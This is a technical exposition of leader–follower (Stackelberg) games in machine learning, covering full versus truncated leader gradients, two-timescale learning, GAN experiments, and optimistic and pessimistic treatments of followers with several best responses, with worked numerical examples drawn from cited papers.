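
The indirect term can still be useful while the follower is catching up. For any b, the direct term is b and the formula for the indirect term gives a − b. Their sum is a, which is the correct slope of F even if B is far from its best response. If A uses only the direct term, its steps depend on B's current error, and with small steps at equal speeds the players spiral in towards zero. With both terms, A moves straight towards zero.

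### When the follower's options depend on the leader

The envelope argument needs a correction if the leader's choice changes the follower's allowed choices. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives an example. In the notation used here, a and b both lie between −1 and 1, L_A = a² + b + 1, and B maximises this loss subject to a + b ≤ 0.

B chooses b = −a, so F(a) = a² − a + 1, whose minimum is 3/4, at a = 1/2. But the direct term is 2a, and a leader following it with small steps would go to a = 0, where its loss is 1, because the direct term leaves out B's response of lowering b as a rises.

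The missing term is the constraint's multiplier times the derivative of the constraint with respect to a. If the constraint is written as −a − b ≥ 0, that derivative is −1. The multiplier is 1, because relaxing the constraint by one unit would let B raise the loss by one unit. The corrected gradient is 2a − 1, which is the slope of F.

F may also have kinks when the follower's options depend on the leader. Goktas and Greenwald therefore prove a version for subgradients, which describe the possible slopes at a kink. Their result requires the loss and the constraints to be convex in the leader's choice and concave in the follower's. The follower must also always have an option that strictly satisfies every constraint.

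They give two algorithms based on this result. The number of iterations needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows at a rate from about ε⁻¹ to ε⁻³, depending on the algorithm and on how strongly the loss curves. They applied the method to Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. The leader sets the prices, which determine what the buyers can afford. The algorithm then amounts to a familiar price-adjustment rule that raises the price of goods in excess demand. It converged in all their experiments, though more slowly in some with non-differentiable utilities, which their theory does not cover.

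### Dropping the indirect term

The truncated gradient keeps only ∂L_A/∂θ_A. It requires no second derivatives, linear solve or stored history, so it is attractive for large models. In the duopoly it equals (3a − 1)/2. At the Stackelberg optimum, a = 1/2, the true slope of F is zero but the truncated gradient is 1/4, so a leader that follows it cuts its output.

The run below uses steps of size 1/3, with B best responding throughout. The last column gives the duopoly's potential φ, whose gradient has each firm's own gradient as a component.

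| Step | A's output a | A's loss F(a) | B's loss | Potential φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | −0.1250 | −0.0625 | −0.3125 |
| 1 | 0.4167 | −0.1215 | −0.0851 | −0.3281 |
| 2 | 0.3750 | −0.1172 | −0.0977 | −0.3320 |
| 3 | 0.3542 | −0.1144 | −0.1043 | −0.3330 |
| Limit | 0.3333 | −0.1111 | −0.1111 | −0.3333 |

A's loss worsens at every step, rising from −1/8 to −1/9, and smaller steps would only slow this down. The method converges to the Nash equilibrium because it descends φ instead of F. In any game, a leader that follows the truncated gradient against a best-responding follower can stop only where each player's own gradient is zero, as it is at any unconstrained Nash equilibrium.

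B gains from A's mistake in this market. If the firms set prices instead, both lose, because A follows the truncated gradient, 3(a − 1)/2, from its Stackelberg price back to the Nash price.

### When truncation is harmless

Truncation does not change the gradient if the indirect term is zero. This happens in unconstrained zero-sum games, in games where the players share a loss, and whenever the follower does not react to small changes in θ_A. For example, if B's capacity is limited to 0.2, the leader's best output is 0.4, and descent on the truncated gradient reaches it because B stays at its limit.

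Dropping the indirect term causes a small error when the game is close to zero-sum. Suppose the follower's loss is −L_A plus a regularisation term (η/2)‖θ_B‖². At the best response, ∂L_A/∂θ_B equals ηθ_B*, so the indirect term is small if η or θ_B* is small and the best response is only moderately sensitive to the leader's parameters.

Even when the indirect term is large, a small enough truncated step lowers F if the truncated gradient makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true one. In the duopoly, the two gradients have opposite signs only between a = 1/3 and a = 1/2. If A starts at 0.8 and takes small truncated steps, its loss falls from −0.08 to −0.125 and then rises to −0.111. If it starts at 0.2, its loss falls all the way from −0.08 to −0.111, and no one could tell from the recorded losses that −0.125 was possible.

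### Estimating the gradient from samples

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act, a leader may be unable to differentiate through the follower's learning process. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, estimate both terms of the leader's gradient from recorded interactions. In their setting, the leader cannot interfere with the follower's training, but it can see the resulting policy and the follower's estimates of future reward.

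The follower maximises its reward plus β times the entropy of its actions, a measure of their randomness. Its best response is then unique. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its expected future reward after that action, entropy bonus included. The indirect term becomes an average over the follower's sampled actions of

(the leader's benefit from the action) × (the gradient of Q with respect to θ_A) / β.

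The benefit is the leader's expected future reward after the action, minus its average over the follower's possible actions in the same situation.

Suppose the follower has two actions and the leader offers an incentive a for the first, which raises that action's Q by a. The leader gains 1 when the follower takes the first action, which happens with probability p. The leader's benefit from that action is then 1 − p, and the formula gives p(1 − p)/β, which is the rate at which p rises with a. The direct term includes the cost of the incentive.

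An earlier formula by Thoma and colleagues (2024) has the same expected value, but it compares gradients of Q for different actions in the same state. Estimating that comparison requires several trajectories from one state, which are hard to collect when there are many states. Kudo and colleagues' formula requires only the trajectories that occurred.

The indirect term is still hard to estimate when β is small. If the first action is worse for the follower by 5β, then p is about 0.007, and roughly half of all batches of 100 choices will not include that action. In those batches the estimated indirect term is zero, so the leader's estimated gradient includes only the cost of the incentive.

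The experiments included the truncated gradient as a baseline. Kudo and colleagues trace this gradient partly to Rajeswaran and colleagues' work on model-based reinforcement learning. One task was a maze with 104 cells, where the leader earned a reward when the follower passed through a target cell. The leader could steer the follower there by placing penalties, but doing so reduced its own reward. With the truncated gradient, the leader got stuck placing no penalties, because the gradient included this reduction but not the penalties' effect on the follower's route.

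In a three-state game, the leader chose how often to reward the follower for visiting a state that was valuable to the leader. With the full gradient, the leader rewarded visits about 53% of the time and the follower nearly always visited. With the truncated gradient, it rewarded them about 40% of the time and the follower visited only about 47% of the time. The truncated gradient did better in a building-control task, where the leader set insulation and airflow and the follower ran the heating and cooling. It still improved the leader's result, but more slowly than the full gradient. Kudo and colleagues describe this task as non-competitive, which fits the expectation that truncation does most harm when the players' interests conflict.

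### Learning at two speeds

Fiez and colleagues (2019) study the case where the follower is still learning while the leader uses the full gradient. At each step, the leader evaluates the formula for ∇F at the follower's current parameters and takes a step of size γ_A. The follower takes an ordinary gradient step of size γ_B on its own loss. Both gradients may contain random noise that averages to zero. The step sizes shrink slowly enough that each player can travel any distance, but fast enough for the noise to average out. The leader's step size must also shrink faster than the follower's, so that γ_A/γ_B goes to zero. In one experiment, the step sizes at step k were 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower, so after 1,000 steps the leader's was a tenth of the follower's.

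A small general-sum game shows why the leader must move more slowly than the follower. Let L_A = −a² + 1.5b² and L_B = (b − a)²/2. B's best response is b = a, so F(a) = a²/2 and the solution is a = b = 0. Evaluated at B's current choice, the leader's gradient is −2a + 3b. With very small steps, the players converge to zero if A moves less than half as fast as B. At equal speeds they spiral away from zero, even though A uses the full gradient.

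Fiez and colleagues define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where ∇F is zero, F curves upwards in every direction, and the follower is at a strict local minimum of its own loss. Their first two propositions concern zero-sum games. By Proposition 1, every stable resting point of the leader-follower dynamics in these games is such an equilibrium. At such a point, a small error in the follower's choice has no first-order effect on the leader's full gradient, as in the example where the two terms always added up to a. The players therefore have separate stability conditions. The leader's requires F to curve upwards, and the follower's requires its own loss to curve upwards.

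According to Proposition 2, the stable Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game that satisfy the corresponding strict conditions are also differential Stackelberg equilibria. This is because the curvature of F equals the curvature of L_A in the leader's own parameters plus a contribution from the follower's response, and in a zero-sum game this contribution is never negative. However, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if L_A = ab − b²/2 − a²/4 = −L_B, ordinary simultaneous descent with small steps converges to a = b = 0, which minimises F(a) = a²/4 but isn't a Nash equilibrium, because A's loss curves downwards in a when b is fixed.

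In general-sum games the guarantee is weaker. Fiez and colleagues prove convergence to a stable attractor if the follower's learning leads to a single best response for each leader choice and the leader's dynamics have a single stable resting point. Local versions of these conditions are enough if both players start close to the solution. Without such conditions, the players may cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

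### Experiments with the full gradient

Fiez and colleagues first tested the method on two games with known solutions. One was a duopoly with a price of 100 minus total output and unit costs of 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. Despite noisy gradients, the firms converged to outputs of 46 and 26, the Stackelberg equilibrium, while simultaneous learning gave about 31 and 34. At the exact solutions, moving first raises the leader's profit from 940 to 1,058 and cuts the follower's from 1,133 to 676. The profits reported in the paper differ from these by up to 2.4%.

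In the other game, each player chose a position on a circle, trying to be close to a preferred spot but far from the other player. The game has several equilibria, and the starting positions determined which one the players reached. Leading improved the leader's loss from −0.77 to −0.81, while the follower's worsened from −1.3 to −1.05.

The remaining experiments trained GANs with the generator as leader. In the simplest experiment, a linear generator learned the covariance matrix of normally distributed data in 3, 9 and 25 dimensions. The full gradient reached the solution in fewer iterations than simultaneous descent, which cycled. The discriminator's loss included a regularisation term, which made the game general-sum. But the discriminator's parameters are zero at the equilibrium and the indirect term vanishes there, so the full gradient's advantage must have come from the path it took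 towards the solution.

Two experiments used small networks to imitate mixtures of normal distributions. With four components, simultaneous descent and the full gradient both produced samples close to the data after 40,000 batches. The curvatures suggested that both had settled near a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium. With eight components, simultaneous descent cycled and performed poorly until the learning rates had shrunk, while the full gradient quickly reached a good solution at the same initial learning rate. By 60,000 batches, simultaneous descent appeared to have reached a Nash equilibrium, and the full gradient a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not Nash.

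The largest test trained a standard convolutional GAN on images of handwritten digits. After 2,900 batches, the generator produced realistic digits. Fiez and colleagues presented this mainly as evidence that the linear solve is feasible for networks with millions of parameters.

In the mixture and digit experiments, Fiez and colleagues replaced H⁻¹ with (H + ηI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, because the discriminator's Hessian is often close to singular. This keeps the solve stable but shrinks the indirect term. In the duopoly, η = 1 would move the leader's resting point from 0.5 to 0.43, and η = 5,000 would move it to within 0.0001 of the Nash equilibrium. They used η = 1 for the mixtures and η = 5,000 for the digits. The digit run therefore used little more than the truncated gradient in every direction where the discriminator's curvature was far below 5,000, so its success is weak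 evidence that the indirect term helps. The curvature measurements for the mixtures also include η, so the equilibria they indicate are those of the regularised update.

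## When the follower has one best response, and when it has several

The formulas for the leader's gradient assume that the follower has one best response, at least near the leader's current choice, and that this response changes smoothly with the leader's choice. Many followers, including most neural networks, do not meet these assumptions. If a follower has several best responses, the leader's loss at a given choice may have more than one value, and it can jump between neighbouring choices.

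### Four separate conditions

The reduced loss F is well defined only if the follower has a best response to each leader action, and only one unless some rule settles ties. For gradient descent on F, the best response should also be continuous in the leader's action, and the formula for ∇F requires it to be differentiable. Each of these conditions can fail while the earlier ones hold.

The follower has no best response if L_B = e^(−b) and b can be any real number, because raising b always lowers the loss. A classifier trained with logistic loss on data that it can separate perfectly has the same problem, since larger weights always fit the data a little better. A continuous loss has a minimum if the permitted choices form a closed and bounded set, or if the loss goes to infinity in every direction.

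The follower has two best responses, b = −1 and b = 1, when its loss is L_B = (b² − 1)². Nearly every neural network has many, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Ties matter to the leader only when the tied responses give it different losses. Swapping units has no such effect if the leader's loss depends only on what the network computes.

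A unique best response can still jump as the leader's choice, a, changes. Suppose L_B = −b, with b between 0 and 1 and the constraint ab ≤ 0. If a is zero or negative, the constraint has no effect and the follower picks b = 1. If a is positive, the only permitted choice is b = 0. The response jumps because the follower's options shrink suddenly from a whole interval to one point. Berge's maximum theorem, which Salas proves in his lecture notes, shows that a unique best response is continuous if L_B is continuous and the set of options is closed and bounded and varies continuously with the leader's choice.

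A continuous best response need not be differentiable. If the follower's loss is L_B = b⁴/4 − ab, the best response is the cube root of a. When the leader moves from 0 to 0.001, the follower moves from 0 to 0.1, and the slope of the response at zero is infinite.

### What strong convexity provides

Strong convexity of L_B in θ_B gives existence, uniqueness and continuity together. Write G(θ_A, θ_B) for the follower's gradient, ∂L_B/∂θ_B. If L_B is μ-strongly convex, then for any two follower choices u and v,

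(G(θ_A, u) − G(θ_A, v)) · (u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖².

A loss with this property grows at least quadratically in every direction, so it has a minimum. If u and v both minimised the loss for the same θ_A, the gradient would be zero at both points. The inequality would then become 0 ≥ μ‖u − v‖², which holds only if u = v.

To see how far the response can move, let u be the best response to θ_A and v the best response to θ_A′. Then G(θ_A, u) = 0 and G(θ_A′, v) = 0. Suppose also that G changes by at most L per unit of change in θ_A. Putting the two zeros into the inequality gives

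μ‖u − v‖² ≤ (G(θ_A′, v) − G(θ_A, v)) · (u − v) ≤ L‖θ_A′ − θ_A‖ ‖u − v‖.

Dividing by μ‖u − v‖ leaves

‖u − v‖ ≤ (L/μ)‖θ_A′ − θ_A‖.

The best response is therefore Lipschitz with constant L/μ. In the duopoly L = 1 and μ = 2, so the constant is 1/2, which equals the magnitude of the slope of b*(a). The same constant applies if the follower must choose from a fixed convex set. If L_A is also Lipschitz, then so is F, which means F cannot jump. But as μ shrinks, the bound on the slope grows, and F can become so steep that it effectively jumps.

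A similar result holds for richer games, where players choose strategies over continuous time while random noise disturbs the system. *Neural Operators Can Play Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Alvarez, Ekren and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the follower's problem is strongly convex, its best response is 1/2-Hölder continuous, meaning that it moves by at most a constant times the square root of the size of the leader's move. This is weaker than the Lipschitz property, since it allows infinite slopes, but it still excludes jumps. Without strong convexity the response can be discontinuous, and the paper gives an example. Continuity matters there because the aim is for a neural network to learn the whole response function, and a continuous model cannot approximate a function with a jump to within a small error everywhere.

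### Non-convex followers

Without convexity, the implicit function theorem still applies wherever the follower's Hessian H is invertible, but it describes only a branch of stationary points near the current one. The branch may not be the best response, and it may come to an end. Consider

L_B = b⁴/4 − b²/2 − ab.

For a between about −0.385 and 0.385, this loss has two local minima, one negative and one positive. The best response is the negative one if a < 0 and the positive one if a > 0, so it jumps from −1 to 1 as a increases through zero. A follower that takes small gradient steps does not jump there. If it starts near −1 and the leader slowly raises a, the follower stays in the negative minimum until a reaches 0.385, where that minimum disappears at b = −0.577, and then moves to the positive minimum at b = 1.155. If the leader then lowers a, the follower stays in the positive minimum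 until a falls to −0.385.

Between these two values, the follower's answer depends on the path the leader took, so the leader's loss can differ between two runs with the same a even though both followers have stopped moving. The follower's sensitivity, 1/(3b² − 1), rises from 0.5 at a = 0 to about 5.3 at a = 0.38, so the leader's gradient gives some warning just before the minimum vanishes, but not at a = 0, where the true best response switches.

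Branches that end are unavoidable in many families of losses, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*. Suppose L_B equals b⁴ − 2b² when a = 0 and b² when a = 1. The first function has three stationary points and the second has one. If H were invertible at every stationary point for every a between 0 and 1, the implicit function theorem would extend all three as separate branches from a = 0 to a = 1, and the second function would have at least three stationary points. So H must be singular at some stationary point for some a in between. This remains true after any small enough change to the loss, because the counts of three and one stay the same.

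They also prove that adding a small random linear term to any smooth L_B makes H invertible, with probability one, at every stationary point for almost every leader choice. The exceptions, called bifurcation points, therefore have zero volume. For losses built from polynomials, they have at least one dimension fewer than the space of leader choices, like a curve in a plane. But a curve can still divide the plane, so a leader may have to cross it. Near a bifurcation point, the follower's loss becomes nearly flat around its minimum, and gradient descent takes many more steps to reach that minimum.

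Neural networks with rectified linear units do not fit this generic case. These units pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The minima therefore form continuous families, and H is singular along each of them. The implicit function theorem does not provide even a local branch unless the problem includes a term, such as a penalty on large weights, that selects one member of the family.

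### A loss that is not a single number

Salas uses a small example to show how ties undermine the definition of F. In the notation used here,

L_A = |a| + b

L_B = −ab, with b between 0 and 1.

With this loss, the follower's best response jumps from b = 0 to b = 1 as a crosses zero. At a = 0 the follower's loss is zero whatever it does, so every b is a best response, and the leader's loss could be any number from 0 to 1.

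| Leader's choice a | Best responses | Leader's loss, most favourable tie | Leader's loss, least favourable tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | all b from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader's best choice is a = 0, with a loss of 0. If the follower breaks it against the leader, the loss at a = 0 is 1. The leader can then get its loss as close to 0 as it likes by choosing a slightly negative a, but no choice gives exactly 0, so the problem has no solution. The infimum (greatest lower bound) of the leader's loss is 0 in both cases.

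### What a jump does to progress tracking

The descent guarantee assumes that the gradient of F changes at a limited rate, which is impossible where F jumps. Suppose the leader in Salas's example starts at a = −0.25 and takes steps of size 0.1, while the follower always best responds. The leader's loss falls from 0.25 to 0.15 to 0.05. The next step takes a to 0.05, and the loss jumps to 1.05. The slope there is 1, so the leader steps back to −0.05, and its loss alternates between 0.05 and 1.05 for the rest of the run.

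Reducing the step size to 0.01 would only make the loss alternate between values close to 0 and 1, even though the training curve looks as if the step size is too large. The slope on each side of the jump contains no information about the jump, so no step size removes it. The leader can at least save the best choice it has found.

A jump can also hide an improvement. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, plot a case with L_A = a² − b² and L_B = −ab, where b again lies between 0 and 1. For negative a, the follower picks 0 and the leader's loss is a². For positive a, it picks 1 and the loss is a² − 1. A leader that starts at a = −0.5 and uses gradient descent with step size 0.1 shrinks a by a fifth at each step. Its loss falls smoothly and levels off at zero, and its gradient also goes to zero. The recorded losses and gradients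 give no sign that a slightly positive a would give a loss close to −1.

Retraining the follower at a checkpoint is less reliable near a tie. In Salas's example at a = −0.001, the follower's gradient has length 0.001, so a follower that starts at b = 1 with a step size of 0.2 needs 5,000 steps to reach its best response at 0. Someone who stopped retraining because the gradient was small would record a leader's loss of 1.001 instead of 0.001. Retraining several copies of the follower from different starting points helps. If the copies' losses are almost equal but the leader's losses against them differ widely, the leader is probably near a tie, and a single value for F would be misleading.

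### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

Two rules turn the leader's problem back into the minimisation of a function. Let R(θ_A) be the best-response set. The optimistic and pessimistic reduced losses are

F_o(θ_A) = the minimum of L_A(θ_A, θ_B) over θ_B in R(θ_A)

F_p(θ_A) = the maximum of L_A(θ_A, θ_B) over θ_B in R(θ_A).

F_o is never above F_p, and they are equal wherever the follower has only one best response.

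The optimistic problem has a solution under fairly mild conditions. Salas's theorem assumes that both losses are continuous (lower semicontinuity is enough for L_A), that the leader's choices form a closed and bounded set, and that the follower's options are closed, bounded and vary continuously with the leader's choice. Then a limit of best responses is itself a best response, so the pairs of a leader choice and a best response to it form a closed and bounded set, on which L_A has a minimum.

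The pessimistic problem also needs the reverse property, that every best response at a point is a limit of best responses at nearby points. In Salas's example, a pessimistic leader must count the bad response b = 1 at a = 0, although the only best response for negative a is 0. The property holds when the follower's loss is linear in its own choice, with coefficients that do not depend on the leader, and the leader affects the follower only through linear constraints. Salas traces this result to a 1987 paper by Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri. His example falls outside this class because the coefficient of b in the follower's loss, −ab, is −a, which depends on the leader.

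Pessimistic problems can also become solvable if the follower may pick any b that brings its loss within ε of the minimum. For negative a in Salas's example, the follower's loss is |a|b, so it may pick any b up to ε/|a|, or up to 1 if that is smaller. A pessimistic leader who stays at least ε away from zero then expects a loss of |a| + ε/|a|. This is lowest at a = −√ε, where it equals 2√ε. With ε = 0.01, the leader chooses −0.1 and expects a loss of at most 0.2. The leader keeps some distance from the tie at a = 0 because the follower could pick a larger b there, which would raise the leader's loss. Real followers never minimise exactly, so this version is often more realistic than either exact rule.

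The pessimistic problem is also harder to solve. An optimistic leader chooses both sets of parameters, subject to θ_B being a best response. The pessimistic problem has three levels: the follower minimises its loss, an adversary picks the best response that is worst for the leader, and the leader minimises its own resulting loss. Stein and Zemkoho report that most work uses either the optimistic form or the assumption of a unique response, which is especially common in machine learning. Pessimistic problems have received less attention because researchers consider them very difficult. They suit a leader who wants protection against the worst case, much as some planners in reinforcement learning guard against the worst of several learned models. Some papers use a weighted average of F_o and F_p to represent a follower who cooperates only partly.

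### When the leader can bring about a favourable tie

Optimism is sometimes justified because the leader can bring about the favourable response. In Conitzer's table game, an optimistic leader plays Down with probability exactly one half and counts on the indifferent follower to play Right. By playing Down slightly more often, the leader makes Right the follower's only best response and gives up almost none of its payoff. A response is inducible if the leader can approach it through small changes to its strategy that leave the follower with only one best response.

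The leader cannot always get the response it wants by slightly changing its own choice. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies finite games where players dislike uncertain payoffs. In one example, the leader chooses a probability p and the follower chooses a probability q. The follower's best response is q = 0 if p is below 1/2, q = 1 if p is above 1/2, and any q if p is exactly 1/2. The leader receives q or 1 − q with equal chance, and values this gamble at its mean minus its average shortfall below the mean. The gamble is therefore worth 1/2 to the leader if q = 1/2, when the payoff is certain, but only 1/4 if q is 0 or 1. An optimistic leader chooses p = 1/2 and assumes the follower will choose q = 1/2. But the leader cannot induce that response by changing p slightly, because any change makes 0 or 1 the follower's only best response.

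Sinha proves that an optimistic equilibrium always exists in these games, while a pessimistic one may not. He also gives two conditions that together make the follower's response unique and continuous, which makes every optimistic equilibrium inducible. The first requires the follower to value a mixture of two random payoffs strictly more than the average of their separate values, unless the payoffs differ only by a constant. The second rules out ties between follower strategies that produce identical payoffs. Computing even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard in general, whereas in ordinary finite games the leader only has to solve one linear programme for each follower action.

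### A pessimistic leader can do worse than at a Nash equilibrium

The proof that a leader does at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium relied on the follower having a unique best response, but it also works for an optimistic leader when the follower has several. If the leader commits to its Nash choice, the follower's Nash choice is one of the best responses, so F_o at that choice is at most the leader's Nash loss.

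The argument fails for a pessimistic leader. Let L_B = 0 and L_A = b for every b between 0 and 1. The follower is indifferent among all its choices, and the leader's choice a affects neither loss. Any a paired with b = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can reduce its loss by changing its choice, and the leader's loss there is 0. But F_p(a) = 1 for every a, so if the leader commits first and the follower breaks ties against it, the leader's loss is 1 higher than at that equilibrium. A small change in a cannot help, because the follower stays indifferent.

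This gap disappears in all but exceptional finite games, by von Stengel and Zamir's result on leader payoffs. However, it is not unusual for a follower to have more parameters than its training data can determine, and such a follower may have a large set of equally good solutions for every leader choice.

### Buying uniqueness with regularisation

Adding a strongly convex term to a convex follower's loss makes its best response unique. Take the bilinear game, in which the leader minimises ab and the follower maximises it. If b can be any real number, the follower has no best response unless a = 0, when every b is one. Now let both players use the objective

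ab − (μ/2)b².

The follower's best response is b = a/μ, and the reduced loss is F(a) = a²/(2μ), which is smooth and has its minimum at zero. Without the added term, and with b between −1 and 1, F(a) is |a| as before, which also has its minimum at zero but has a kink there.

With both the limits and the added term, the reduced loss is a²/(2μ) for |a| up to μ and |a| − μ/2 beyond that. It is never above |a| and at most μ/2 below it, and this gap is the bias that the added term introduces. A smaller μ reduces the bias, but the gradient of the reduced loss changes at a rate of up to 1/μ, so the descent guarantee requires steps smaller than 2μ. With μ = 0.1, the bias is at most 0.05 and steps must be smaller than 0.2. With μ = 0.01, both bounds are ten times smaller.

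The added term can also move the leader's best choice. Suppose the leader's loss also includes (a − 0.5)²/2. Without regularisation, the loss is |a| + (a − 0.5)²/2, which has its minimum of 0.125 at a = 0. With μ = 0.1, the regularised minimum is at a = 0.045, where the regularised loss is 0.114 but the original loss is 0.149. The leader therefore makes a worse choice while recording a loss below the true minimum of 0.125. The original loss at the regularised minimum exceeds the true minimum by at most μ/2, because the regularised loss stays within μ/2 of the original one at every a.

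In non-convex problems, the added term can distort the follower's response much more. The follower's loss L_B = b⁴/4 − b²/2 − ab has second derivative −1 at b = 0, so adding (μ/2)b² makes it strongly convex only if μ is greater than 1. With μ = 2 the response is unique and smooth. But at a = 0 that response is b = 0, a local maximum of the original loss, while the follower's true best responses are −1 and 1. The leader would be optimising against a follower that behaves quite differently from the real one.

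The entropy bonus in Kudo and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments and the penalties that keep a language model near a reference model work in the same way. Either term introduces bias only when the leader adds it for convenience and it isn't part of what the real follower minimises.

### Best-response sets that move smoothly

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 drop the requirement of a unique response. In their work on set smoothness, Chen and colleagues rely on the error bound described earlier, with constant τ, which allows several best responses. They also assume that the best-response set is non-empty, closed and convex, that the follower has no constraints, that the losses are smooth, and that L_A is Lipschitz in θ_B.

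The best-response set then moves by at most Lτ per unit of change in the leader's choice. For a strongly convex follower, τ = 1/μ, so the constant is again L/μ. Chen and colleagues also need a stronger property, set smoothness, which concerns two leader choices and a third on the line between them. For any best response to the third choice, the first two must have best responses that lie close to each other and whose weighted average almost equals the response to the third. The error is proportional to the squared distance between the first two choices.

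From this they prove that F_p is weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ_A‖² makes it convex. Similarly, F_o is weakly concave. Both functions are continuous, but F_p can have kinks that point down, like |a|, and F_o can have kinks that point up, like −|a|.

Their algorithm estimates the slope by comparing the reduced loss at two points on opposite sides of the current choice, in a random direction. It reaches points that are nearly Clarke stationary, where, roughly, some average of the nearby gradients is almost zero. The bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to √(m/T), where m is the number of leader parameters and T the number of steps, so halving the error itself takes about 16 times as many steps. These points need not be near a minimum. For example, the peak of −|a| is Clarke stationary because the slopes 1 and −1 on its two sides average to zero.

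The assumptions suit a linear model with more weights than training examples, when the leader sets the training labels and the model minimises squared error. They rarely suit neural networks. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units have the same loss, but averaging their weights usually gives a network that computes a different function, so the best-response set is not convex. Constraints can also break the result. Chen and colleagues give an example where the follower picks the point in a unit square closest to a target set by the leader. The follower's response is always unique, but F_p has a concave kink, so it is not weakly convex.

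### Responses that a real follower computes

Jiang and colleagues redefine the response as the point where the follower ends up when it runs a fixed algorithm from a fixed starting point with fixed step sizes. They argue that a follower with a non-convex loss usually cannot find its global minimum, so a leader should not plan as if it could. If the algorithm keeps returning to several points, the leader assumes it will get the most favourable one.

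This response is usually possible to compute, but it can still jump. Let L_B = (b − a)⁴ − 2(b − a)², which has minima at a − 1 and a + 1 and a local maximum at a. A follower that runs gradient descent from b = 0 ends at a + 1 if a is negative and at a − 1 if a is positive. At a = 0 it starts on the maximum and stays there.

To remove the jumps, Jiang and colleagues average the leader's loss over small random changes to its choice, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ξ. The leader can estimate the gradient of this average by running the follower's algorithm on several perturbed choices. In Salas's example, the averaged loss has a minimum near a = −0.10 when ξ = 0.05 and near a = −0.027 when ξ = 0.01, so the leader keeps a safe distance from the jump, as it does with the careless follower. But the gradient of the averaged loss can change at a rate of up to f/ξ², where f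 is a bound on the size of the leader's loss, so halving ξ divides the guaranteed step size by four.

The method assumes that the leader's choices form a closed, bounded and convex set, that both losses are sufficiently smooth, and that the jumps and bifurcation points have zero total volume. The paper bounds the number of evaluations the leader needs to approach a stationary point of the averaged problem when the follower uses a variant of Newton's method. In tests on min-max problems that were neither convex nor concave, the method converged from every random starting point, while gradient descent-ascent cycled in several cases.

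The result applies only to the follower's particular algorithm. If the follower later uses a different learning rate or starting point, it may settle on a different response, and the leader's choice may no longer be optimal. This restriction is reasonable inside a training program, because the same programmer sets both players' algorithms. A leader facing an independent company or person would rarely know the follower's algorithm.

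### Selecting a response with a vanishing incentive

Optimistic and pessimistic rules describe what a leader expects, but a leader that learns by interacting with real followers has to work with the responses it observes. Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026) make this point in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* with an example in which two followers can settle at any point on a line of Nash equilibria. They prove that the leader's choice can converge only if the followers' selection of an equilibrium also converges. When the followers keep switching between equilibria, the leader's updates oscillate too.

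When the followers' game has several equilibria, the leader can select one by adding an incentive βφ, where φ is a strongly convex function of the followers' choices. For any positive β, the followers have a unique equilibrium. As β shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches the one that minimises φ among the equilibria of the original game. Because the incentive vanishes in this limit, it leaves no bias in the followers' game.

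The method requires each follower's loss to be convex in its own choice and the followers' game to be monotone, so that their equilibria form a convex set. The leader adjusts its choice and the incentive together, using only the followers' observed responses and not their losses, and converges to a solution of the game with the selected equilibria. This solution is generally a stationary point, because the problem is usually non-convex. In the paper's example, a leader that knows an equilibrium is being selected, but treats it as fixed when computing its gradient, converges to a point that is not stationary.

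The guarantee also assumes that the leader's reduced loss is smooth after the selection, which a unique selection does not ensure. In Salas's example, φ affects the selection only at a = 0, since the follower has a single best response everywhere else, so the jump from 0 to 1 remains for every φ. If φ = (b − 1)²/2, the leader's best choice for a small positive β is a = −β, with a loss of β. As β goes to zero, this choice approaches a = 0, where φ selects b = 1 and the leader's loss is 1. The limiting problem has no minimiser, like the pessimistic one.

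### The pessimistic problem as one minimisation

Stein and Zemkoho keep the pessimistic rule but remove two of its three levels. They assume that L_A is concave in θ_B, that L_B and the follower's constraints are convex in θ_B, that the constraints meet a weak regularity condition, and that for every leader choice, one of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader. Maximising L_A over the tied best responses is then a concave problem, so they can use duality to replace it with a minimisation that has the same value. All three levels are now minimisations and can be merged into one.

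If the follower has no constraints, the leader minimises

L_A(θ_A, θ_B) − w[L_B(θ_A, θ_B) − L_B(θ_A, z)]

over θ_A, θ_B, z and a number w ≥ 0, subject to ∂L_A/∂θ_B = w ∂L_B/∂θ_B. Here z stands for the follower's best response, and w is the price of choosing a θ_B that is worse for the follower than z. With constraints, the formula gains further multipliers.

Every global solution of this problem gives a global solution of the pessimistic one, and vice versa. A local solution of this problem gives a local solution of the pessimistic one only under extra continuity conditions. When all the losses and constraints are linear, this problem is quadratic, and standard software can handle it even though it is not convex. In preliminary experiments, algorithms based on the new form could outperform existing methods. Stein and Zemkoho conclude that pessimistic problems may be no harder than optimistic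 ones. However, the usual second-order test for a local minimum fails at every candidate solution, so an algorithm cannot use it to confirm that a candidate is a local minimum.

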